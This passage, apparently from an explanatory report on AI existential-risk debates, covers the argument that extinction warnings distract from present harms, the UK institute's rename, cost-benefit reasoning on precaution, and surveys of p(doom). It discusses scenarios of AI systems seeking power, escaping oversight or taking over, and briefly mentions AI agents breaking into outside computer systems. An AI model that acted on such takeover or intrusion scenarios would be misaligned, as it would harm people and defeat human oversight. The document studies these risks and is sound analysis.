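Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about existential risk, looked in late 2023 for signs that the wave of warnings that spring had drawn institutions' attention away from present harms. Biden's executive order on AI dealt with present harms at length, and Joy Buolamwini, who had criticised the attention to existential risk, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four discussions of risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald counted this as some evidence that existential risk was crowding out present harms, but thought it natural for an international meeting to concentrate on worldwide dangers.

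Critics continued to receive funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, $1.1 million over two years, or about $550,000 a year. Its 2021 grant to DAIR was $1 million over three years, or about $333,000 a year. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced that they would spend more than $200 million to address present harms.

Grunewald also compared Google searches, measuring changes in standard deviations, which show how much a quantity usually varies. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for "copyright" fell by the same amount. Most other topics showed no clear effect. People search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI, and some other event could have changed how often people searched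 for several of these topics at once.

These signs fit a growing pool of attention better than a fixed one, but they cover less than a year, and foundations may have planned the grants before the warnings. They are also a poor guide to what came later. President Trump rescinded Biden's order among his first acts on returning to office in January 2025, for reasons that had little to do with fear of extinction. This removed much of what Grunewald had found reassuring.

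### The British institute that dropped bias

Britain provides a better test because one of its institutions openly stopped working on a present harm. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for the institute's early tests of AI systems: misuse, the strength of safeguards, loss of control, and effects on society, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the renamed institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

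Someone who believes the distraction claim could argue that the more frightening danger had drawn attention away from the lesser one. A letter from Kyle (2025) to the chair of the House of Commons science committee lends this some support. Kyle wrote that the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, some of which might come from AI models themselves and not just from people misusing them.

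But most of the stated reasons concerned national security, crime and economic growth. The institute gained a team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse, which are also present harms. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records Kyle's assurance that other parts of the department were dealing with bias. It also records the claim that the new name reflected priorities the institute had "always" had. That claim is hard to reconcile with the founding document.

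Critics of the change mostly blamed national security priorities and American politics rather than existential risk. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that they worried the government was turning from safety to national security, and the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, pointed to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, saw an attempt to align with the Trump administration, which was hostile to work on diversity and discrimination. That same week, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris.

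The institute, AISI, still lists control and autonomy among its research areas, along with AI's influence on people's views and the resilience of society. It set up a resilience team in response to problems that include chatbots drawing young people towards self-harm. Meyer mistakenly thought the institute had stopped studying loss of control, which would have been the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts.

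The episode shows that a government can drop research on bias while keeping research on loss of control, but politics and security explain the decision better than fear of extinction does. That fear also helped create the institute, and without that fear Britain might have had no such body to study bias in 2023.

### Coverage after Coxon's resignation

When Hoes and Gilardi published their study, Arvind Narayanan, who had co-written the 2023 reply to the extinction statement, said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction of individuals from competition between the groups that lobby governments, and thought neither had happened. He said that since Biden's order, the safety and ethics groups had often benefited from each other's work, although they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

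In October 2026, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complained about the news media. When AI agents broke into outside computer systems that summer, the story got a few headlines and orders of magnitude less attention than Coxon's resignation and talk of extinction got in September. Hacks are in the news every day, and this one did no known harm to ordinary people. Extinction is visceral, and people who worked on AI safety were eager to talk about it once there was a newsworthy event. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers spend far too little on defending against severe cyberattacks and pandemics, and that the case for spending more does not depend on superintelligence.

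Coxon's post got more than 100 million views, far more than earlier warnings from departing insiders. According to Fortune (2026), Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about one million. So such warnings do not automatically attract a huge audience.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain well why the media prefer one story to the other, but this preference doesn't show that one takes attention from the other. The break-ins received little coverage in July, before Coxon resigned, so the resignation cannot have been the reason. The resignation would have been a distraction only if it had reduced later coverage of the break-ins, and it may well have increased that coverage, since many reports on Coxon also described them. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Scientific American),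 Hall used the resignation to present security experts' view that incidents already on record called for tighter oversight and not for panic. To settle the matter, someone would have to count articles about cyber risks before and after 8 September, and allow for the new incidents that companies disclosed in October.

### When a warning counts as a distraction

Steven Byrnes argues that critics apply the distraction claim selectively. Nobody complains, he says, that talk of police incompetence distracts from police corruption, although newspapers have limited space for both. If anything, stories about one make editors more interested in the other. He infers that the critics' real worry is that taking extinction seriously would raise the standing of people they disagree with on much else, and lower their own. He compares this to an American on the left calling the war on drug cartels a distraction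 from treating addiction, which sounds natural because the people who favour each policy are usually political opponents.

His observation about rivalry is plausible, but he overstates how unusual the complaint is. Richards and his co-authors worried that concern about extinction by AI would distract from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, none of which is a rival theory about AI. The complaint could also be true even if people made it only when it suited them.

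A reader of Byrnes's essay offered a better defence of the critics. To someone who thinks existential risk from AI is absurd, discussing it alongside present harms is like discussing demonic possession of police officers alongside police corruption. If every interviewer asked a police reformer about demons, the reformer would reasonably call the subject a distraction. Byrnes replied that a reformer who saw the believers as allies would probably be more diplomatic and try to redirect their anger towards corruption. That may be so, but the reformer would still be right that the interviews had wasted time.

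The demon example works only because demons do not exist. A fire alarm takes everyone's attention from a lecture, but nobody calls it a distraction if the building is on fire. If victims of present harms did lose a law or a grant because of warnings about extinction, advocates of the existential argument ought to count that loss, though it would not be evidence of how large the danger is. Grunewald came to think that the argument over distraction was keeping people from the more important argument. If the two sides agreed on how large the risks are, they would disagree little about where attention should go.

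## Who bears the burden of proof, and how probable the danger must be

The two sides disagree about how large the risk from AI is, and no experiment will settle the question soon, so each tends to put the burden of proof on the other. Sceptics say that anyone who predicts the end of humanity has to prove it, while those who think the danger is serious answer that the people building the technology should have to prove it safe.

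Much of this disagreement comes from applying the same standard of evidence to belief and action. Believing that AI will cause an existential catastrophe requires evidence that makes it more likely than not, but acting against the danger may require much less. An engineer who finds a crack in a bridge can close the bridge overnight without believing that it will collapse, and her decision was still right if the crack proves harmless. So even if a sceptic shows that a catastrophe is unlikely, precautions may still be justified.

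How bad extinction would be should affect whether we act on the risk from AI, but it is not evidence that AI will cause extinction. Similarly, if a bridge has a 2% chance of collapsing, the chance is 2% whether five people or five hundred would be on it, although there is more reason to close it if five hundred would be.

### The costs of error

The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that how much evidence people demand should depend partly on the consequences of a mistake. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes her comparison of a hospital with a court. An emergency department tries above all to avoid false negatives, such as sending home a patient who is having a heart attack, so it accepts a very high rate of false positives and keeps in many people who turn out to be well. A criminal court tries to avoid false positives, because convicting an innocent person is so bad, and accepts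 that some guilty people will go free.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two standards can be. Call the cost of acting needlessly A and the cost of failing to act when the danger is real B. Acting is then better on average whenever the probability of the danger is above

A / (A + B).

If missing a heart attack is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary night in hospital, doctors should keep in anyone with more than a 1% chance of having one. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 90%. A 5% probability is therefore enough to keep a patient in hospital but far too low to convict a defendant.

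Douglas applies the same standard to scientists and rejects excusing them from considering the consequences of being wrong. When a scientist tells the public that a danger is negligible, people may rely on that claim.

Whether AI is more like the hospital or the court in her examples depends on the measure proposed. Asking a company to run another safety test is like keeping a patient in overnight. Banning a technology for a generation is closer to a prison sentence, because a mistaken ban would seriously harm people who did nothing to deserve it.

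### Price's low bar

Huw Price, who had already criticised *Nature* for dismissing the risk, thinks the public lacks a memorable phrase for the basic safety rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He proposes "big bang, low bar" and hopes it will become as familiar as "correlation is not causation".

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that freezing weather made a launch too dangerous. Their managers at first recommended a delay, but overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected angrily. The shuttle exploded after launch, killing all seven people aboard. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers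 to estimate the risk, they said it was about 1 in 100.

The shuttle's earlier record could not have shown who was right. It had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but even at the engineers' figure of 1 loss in 100 flights, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. A run that short is weak evidence against a danger of that size. For the same reason, nobody can infer much from the fact that AI has not yet caused an existential catastrophe.

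AI might kill eight billion people rather than seven people, so Price looks for a stricter standard and suggests commercial aviation. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI. Anyone who dismisses the danger would then have to be 99.99999% sure, so Price concludes that they carry the heavier burden of proof. He accepts that both camps include leading scientists, but complains that the dismissive ones have not asked how likely they are to be wrong.

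The aviation figure is hard to apply because it is a risk per flight, and AI has no obvious equivalent. If companies released 100 models a year and each carried a risk of 1 in 10 million, the yearly risk would be 1 in 100,000. The aviation figure is also a standard for how much danger to tolerate, so it is little help to a government deciding what to spend on reducing the danger. Price's principle is a good answer to an editor who ridicules the subject, but it does not rebut a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 and explains why.

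### Asking sceptics how humanity survives

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) shift the burden in a different way. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the premises, and Cappelen and colleagues ask which one and why. They describe four main ways in which humanity might survive.

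1. **Technical plateau.** Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough. The difficulty is that progress has been fast and well funded, and that millions of merely human-level systems in charge of weapons and the economy might be dangerous too.
2. **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research. Every country would have to take part, although each would gain by carrying on, and the ban would have to last.
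3. **Alignment.** Powerful AI systems have no goal that leads them to destroy people. But companies will train AI to help some people compete against others, and AI systems and humans will need the same scarce resources.
4. **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable any system that means to destroy them. Every safeguard can fail, however, and small risks add up. A 0.1% chance of disaster each year comes to about 63% over a thousand years.

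The time scale matters because Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, while Carlsmith's estimate stopped at 2070. Their own definition of "existential risk" also covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It excludes a world in which AI governs but people still run their private lives.

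On this model, AI destroys humanity only if all four stories fail. If each has a 50% chance of succeeding when the ones before it have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance, the probability of destruction falls to 1 in 10,000, and if each has a 10% chance, it rises to about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues think it is unreasonable to give every story a 90% chance, given the difficulties they describe. They add that someone who sees at least a 20% chance of AI getting past both plateaus must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work to keep the total below 5%.

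This is a fair challenge to anyone who says the danger is practically nil, since they are relying on some survival story whether or not they have thought about it. Finding a gap in one account of how AI might kill everyone does not explain why humanity will be safe. But people do not usually ask how humanity will survive a new invention, because they have no reason to expect the invention to destroy it. Asking for a survival story is only as reasonable as the second premise, which needs its own argument.

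### The claim that needs support first

Sceptics often state this objection as the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Svarc (2025) makes it more carefully in *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on *AI Survival Stories*. Powerful states have long-term goals, favour some people over others and come into conflict, yet nobody concludes from this alone that they will destroy humanity. That conclusion would also require a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the kind of leader who might use them. Svarc thinks Cappelen and colleagues need to describe a mechanism for AI too, because they show that AI systems might want power, but not that the systems would pursue it even if that meant destroying humanity.

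Cappelen and colleagues reply that they meant to show only that optimists should be less confident in alignment, not that it will fail. They also doubt the comparison with states, which keep the peace partly by deterrence. Deterrence works between rivals of similar strength, but people might have no way to deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves.

Svarc is right about belief, because a possible conflict is a long way from extinction, and anyone who claims that one leads to the other has to support each step. The slogan has less force against taking precautions. Someone might start by giving the danger a probability of 1 in 1,000, then find evidence that is 20 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. That would raise the probability to about 2%. This person still wouldn't believe that the catastrophe will happen, but 2% is a high risk of everyone's death.

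Dung, another commentator, thinks neither side is entitled to treat its view as the default. Listing ways to survive tends to exaggerate the danger because the list leaves out any that nobody thought of, so Dung treats the result as an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Arguments like Carlsmith's give a lower limit, as Carlsmith accepted. The original four survival stories leave out a world in which many superhuman AI systems prevent one another from taking over. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth story and concede that their method gives an upper limit, but they doubt that they have overlooked much.

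The effect of an overlooked survival story depends on probabilities nobody knows. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, points out that adding four unknown stories, each with a 50% chance, would cut the 6.25% estimate to about 0.4%. A different correction raises the 6.25% to about 9.4%, because some oversight methods would use trustworthy AI to watch other AI, and these are unavailable if alignment has already failed. Both corrections are reasonable, so the method is better for showing what a sceptic assumes than for measuring the risk.

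### A rule for deciding when to act

If neither side wins by default, people still have to decide what to do while the probability is uncertain. A standard approach is to compare the expected benefit of a measure with its cost. A measure is worth taking when

p × r × L > C,

where p is the probability of the catastrophe without the measure, r is the share of that probability the measure would remove, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is everything the measure costs, including benefits people give up.

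Suppose a research programme costs $10 billion and would remove a thousandth of the risk, so r = 0.001. L is the eight billion people now alive, excluding future generations.

| Probability of catastrophe (p) | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800,000 | $12,500 |
| 1% | 80,000 | $125,000 |
| 0.1% | 8,000 | $1.25 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.8 | $12.5 billion |

If the danger has a 1% probability, the programme is a bargain compared with most public safety spending, but at Price's 1 in 10 million it is a waste of money. A probability high enough to justify taking a danger seriously is therefore not always high enough to justify a particular measure against it.

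The programme's break-even point depends on how much a government would pay to save a life. American agencies use about $10 million, a figure based on what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of dying. A worldwide average would be lower because most people are poorer than Americans. At $1 million a life, the programme breaks even when p is 1 in 800.

The table also shows how much the result depends on r. If the research achieved nothing, no probability of catastrophe would justify paying for it. Public argument is mostly about p, although r is just as important and often harder to estimate.

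### What present lives alone would justify

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this reasoning to AI in more detail. He begins with the American figure of $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% chance of death worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American economic output per person. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that amount could justify spending 5% to 10% of income annually, before allowing for how well the spending works.

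Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk over the next decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. Even so, the best level of spending in the model is 15.8% of output every year for ten years. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, and it was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs. One percent of US output is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of output during the COVID-19 pandemic, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk.

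In 33.1% of the simulations, however, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or the spending did too little. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 0.24%, so the right amount would also be zero if the risk were 0.1% instead of the baseline 1%. Jones's result therefore strongly supports spending if the risk is around 1% and money can reduce it, but both are assumptions in the model, and nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of spending would reduce the risk.

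In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar result by a different method. They find that even if the risk is only about 1%, an estimate they attribute to Yann LeCun, a government acting in everyone's interest would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid the catastrophe. This figure is for complete protection, because they compare against a future in which AI is certain to be safe, and partial protection would be worth less.

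In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make the political case for leaving future generations out of the calculation. They say that if the loss of all future people would be an overwhelming moral loss, as the usual longtermist argument holds, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would reject such a policy, so they conclude that democracies cannot base their decisions on the longtermist argument, and they argue that democracies don't need to.

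"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" considers a set of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. It assumes that the measures would cut 0.1 percentage points from the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. To make this plausible, it claims that in a thousand possible worlds that all fit present evidence, the measures would prevent such a catastrophe in at least one. Since five in nine people would die in the catastrophe, the measures would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At a low value of $7 million a life, and after a steep discount because the benefit comes later, those lives are worth $646 billion.

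AI accounts for only a small part of this package, at most about $10 billion, so the result does not by itself justify spending on AI safety. But by the same method, that part would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by only about 1 in 65,000. Someone who rejects longtermism, or who sides with Finneron-Burns against Parfit on why extinction is bad, can still accept this calculation.

### Pascal's mugging

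Multiplying probabilities by losses can lead to absurd results. The best-known example is a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with magical benefits for as many people as you like. You don't believe the promise, but however small a probability you assign to it, the stranger can name a number of people large enough that handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it. Someone who always follows expected value would therefore hand over the wallet every time a stranger made such a promise.

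Price takes the objection seriously, because without an answer to it his principle might forbid almost anything that someone calls dangerous enough. He replies that the objection does not apply to AI at present, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. He adds that people should ask whether those raising the alarm know the subject. It is a separate question where the experts' estimates come from and whether they deserve trust. But the case for danger from AI at least has experiments and arguments that people can examine, unlike a stranger's promise, which comes with no evidence.

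Counting only the living also protects against Pascal's mugging, because it fixes L at eight billion and nobody can rescue a weak argument by naming a larger number. Removing a danger with a probability of one in a trillion then saves 0.008 lives in expectation, which justifies almost nothing. If L includes 10¹⁶ future people, removing the same danger saves 10,000 lives in expectation, and a tiny probability can again justify large demands.

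The problem can also arise when r, the share of the danger that an action removes, is tiny. Suppose the danger is 5%, but a particular conference or donation would remove only a billionth of it. The expected saving is 0.4 lives, and nobody could tell whether the real effect was a billionth, zero or slightly negative. So even a high probability of catastrophe does not make every AI safety project a good use of money.

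### What delay would cost

Precaution also harms people if it delays something useful. Advanced AI might cure diseases and make people much richer, so C should include everything lost by slowing it down.

In a set of slides, Jones (2025) also studies this trade-off, considering AI that would speed up economic growth but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. The acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, people should accept a risk of up to 33%. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, the limit drops to 2% or less, because a person who already lives well gains more from additional years of life than from more consumption. The limit rises again, to about 25%, if AI would also halve death rates. For an individual, dying of cancer and dying because of AI are equally bad,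 so it can make sense to accept one risk to escape the other.

This reasoning counts extinction only as eight billion separate deaths. Anyone who thinks the end of humanity is an additional loss should set the limit lower. Jones also compares developing AI with never having it, whereas most proposals for caution would only postpone it.

Postponing advanced AI could mean losing people it would have saved. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AI would immediately prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would lose 30 million lives, or 0.375% of eight billion. The delay would then save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 0.375 percentage points. That would mean removing about a twenty-seventh of a 10% risk, or more than a third of a 1% risk, and the latter is a lot to expect from one year. The assumption about cures is very optimistic,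 since treatments take years to test and distribute, so a delay would probably lose far fewer lives. It would still lose some, though advocates of a pause sometimes write as if it would lose none.

### When precaution adds to the danger

A measure can also make the catastrophe more likely, in which case r is negative. Grossi's example is nuclear power. After accidents such as Chernobyl, governments and investors lost interest in new reactors, which may have slowed the development of safer designs. Similarly, if people tried to ban AI research and its funding disappeared, powerful AI could still arrive, mostly by improving itself, and people would face it with outdated methods of control.

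The possibility that a ban would fail and raise the risk weakens the case for a ban but doesn't defeat it. Suppose the risk is 10% with no ban, zero if a ban holds, and 20% if it fails. A ban with a 60% chance of holding lowers the risk to 8%, while one with a 40% chance raises it to 12%. Advocates of a ban therefore have to argue both that AI is dangerous and that the ban would probably last.

Safety work might backfire too. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety device that stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. They suggest that people should be ready to respond to accidents with stricter rules, but they do not recommend causing accidents. In a commentary on their paper, Vredenburgh warns that a regulator who kept safety rules loose in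 the hope of a useful disaster would be treating its victims merely as a means. The example shows that the effect of a precaution can be hard to predict, but it is a poor reason to neglect safety, since the benefit of preventing the accident is certain and it is a guess that the accident would lead to a ban.

Some people would prefer to avoid these sums and rely on the precautionary principle, which, roughly, forbids policies that carry a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm, even if their expected benefits are large. Vredenburgh objects that whether the principle forbids something depends on how many decisions one considers together. Suppose the principle forbids risks above 1%, and there are 1,000 separate decisions to release a slightly stronger AI system, each adding a risk of 1 in 10,000. Each release is permissible by itself, but together they carry a risk of about 9.5%. The principle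 doesn't specify whether a regulator should judge the single release or the whole series, and Vredenburgh expects politicians to judge each release separately.

Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a political difficulty but think an ideal regulator could overcome it. They argue that each release makes the next one more likely, because society comes to depend on AI, and that the regulator should count this effect when deciding on the current release. At some point the accumulated risk would cross the limit and require a ban. Their answer makes the principle more consistent, but it also requires the probability estimates that the principle seemed to avoid.

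### Thorstad on the arithmetic of the far future

Thorstad thinks many estimates of existential risk are too high. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he argues that calculations that include vast numbers of future people often also inflate the value of reducing that risk.

One of his examples comes from Bostrom, who imagined Earth supporting about 10¹⁶ future lives over a billion years. Lowering the total risk by 10⁻⁸ would then be worth 10⁸ lives, which makes a tiny effort look enormously valuable. Thorstad points out that humanity would have to survive ten million centuries to reach that total. Even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long, at a constant level of risk, requires a danger of only about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's danger at 15% to 20%. The supposedly tiny effort would therefore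 have to cut the danger by a factor of around 100,000 and keep it that low, which nobody now alive can do.

Another mistake is to ignore other dangers when estimating the value of preventing one catastrophe. If every century carries a 20% risk from all causes, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries after this one. Preventing a catastrophe now therefore saves four centuries of human life on average, even if the Earth could support people for 10,000 centuries. Thorstad applies this correction to a published estimate that work against biological threats costs about $0.13 to $5 per year of life saved. The cost rises to between $50 and $200, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. He also objects that such calculations assume a large and constant population, although it might shrink.

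Surprisingly, pessimism about the future weakens the longtermist case for preventing any one disaster, unless the danger is high now and will soon fall permanently to a very low level. Thorstad's objection would then lose most of its force, but longtermists would have to explain why they expect the danger to fall that way.

This criticism does little to weaken calculations that count only present people. The eight billion in L are already alive, and how many of them a catastrophe would kill doesn't depend on whether humanity would otherwise have lasted four centuries or 10,000. The criticism does mean that p and r in the rule must cover the same period, so a programme that lowers the risk for ten years should get no credit for safety in the next century.

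### Modest and drastic measures

The emergency department's standard suits measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as research, testing and better monitoring. Omitting them could be disastrous if the danger is real, while adopting them unnecessarily would waste some money and time. A 1% probability of catastrophe, or even somewhat less, is enough to justify them if there is decent evidence that they work. A sceptic who opposes even these measures needs to argue either that the risk is far below 1% or that the measures are useless.

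A drastic measure has to reduce the risk by more to be justified. A worldwide ban that cut global output by 5% for ten years would cost about $50 trillion. If a life is valued at $1 million, the ban would have to save 50 million lives in expectation, which means lowering the probability of extinction by at least 0.625 percentage points. If the ban removed half the risk, it would be worth the cost when the risk is above 1.25%. If countries evaded it so widely that it removed only a twentieth, the risk would have to be above 12.5%.

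Even these thresholds are far below the probability at which anyone should believe that the catastrophe will happen. The near certainty a court requires to convict is therefore too strict a standard for the danger itself, though it is more appropriate for some of the measures against it. Enforcing a ban might require governments to search, punish or spy on people, and what those people would lose can't be expressed as a sum of money. Those who propose such powers should have strong evidence that the powers would work, that milder ones would fail, and that governments would give them up if the danger turned out not to be real. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can support a large research programme and oppose the ban without contradiction.

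## What the probability estimates are worth

P(doom) is an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term became mainstream after Coxon's resignation, according to *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026). Published estimates range from far below 1% to well above 50%. Some of that spread is real disagreement, and some comes from differences in who was surveyed and which outcomes they were asked about.

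### The main surveys

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Each answered one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

A year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, had held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events such as elections and wars). The participants debated for months and could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction before 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12% (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024, *AI existential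 risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*). Three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's estimates, from May and June 2026, of the chance of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The panel gave separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

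| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |
| AI experts | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
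| AI experts | 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
| AI experts | 2026 | The same, if progress is rapid | 10% |

The 2026 figures are the most recent, but they are not estimates of existential risk, because they include disasters from which humanity could recover and leave out a permanent takeover that kills nobody. The probability the experts would give to an existential catastrophe could therefore be higher or lower than 10%.

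The 2023 answers are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could destroy humanity, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Yet researchers asked only about loss of control gave a median of 10%, while those asked about AI advances in general gave 5%. Different people answered the two versions, but Grace and colleagues assigned them at random, with more than 600 people in each group. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question included the odds of some other rare events.

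### Who answers

Who is asked can matter as much as how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of around 50% from an audience at Harvard before the event began. The organisers had adapted one of the 2023 questions, adding the word "unimpeded", but the answers most likely differed because people who attend an event about extinction are already worried about it.

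Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, thinks the researchers' survey has a similar problem. He read the questions and declined to take part because many of them assumed an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only 15% of those invited took the survey. If sceptics refused more often than others, the true median would be lower.

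Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of superhuman AI also gave a median of 5%. People who were already very worried about AI therefore did not produce the result, though nobody knows what the 85% who did not respond would have said.

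In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a larger survey, from June and July 2024, in which they asked researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. This need not contradict Grace's survey, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The 2024 survey had 4,260 usable responses from almost 100,000 invitations, or about 4%, so it is at least as open to bias as Grace's. O'Donovan and colleagues chose not to ask for probabilities because they think these hide how uncertain and varied scientists' opinions are.

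Experts may also disagree because some have never studied the argument. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Learning these ideas may make people worry, but worried people also have more reason to learn them, and sceptics may see no point in studying a field that seems misguided. Either way, people who are skilled at building AI systems evidently do not always know the arguments about controlling them.

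### Whether anyone can calculate the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should disregard all these figures. When they republished their essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they wrote that the estimates had not become more rigorous and that p(doom) mainly serves to "launder vague intuitions and fears" through numbers. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

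Their argument begins with how people normally justify a probability. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. No such class exists for extinction by AI. Some forecasters have tried using animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution, but we can't learn from either whether people can build a superintelligence or control one.

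A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has ended civilisation, but scientists have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of how companies, governments and AI systems will behave. The participants in the 2022 tournament mostly speculated, for example that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

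Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary predictions is almost no evidence of skill with very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives an estimate below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their estimates differ on only 1% of the questions, and only slightly. Under one standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster is better.

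They go too far in concluding that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 1,000 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Those estimates imply that about ten of the events should happen, and that the chance of none happening is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If none did, the exaggeration would be obvious. But the test would show only that the forecaster exaggerates dangers of the kinds tested, so it would not make up for the lack of a reference class for AI.

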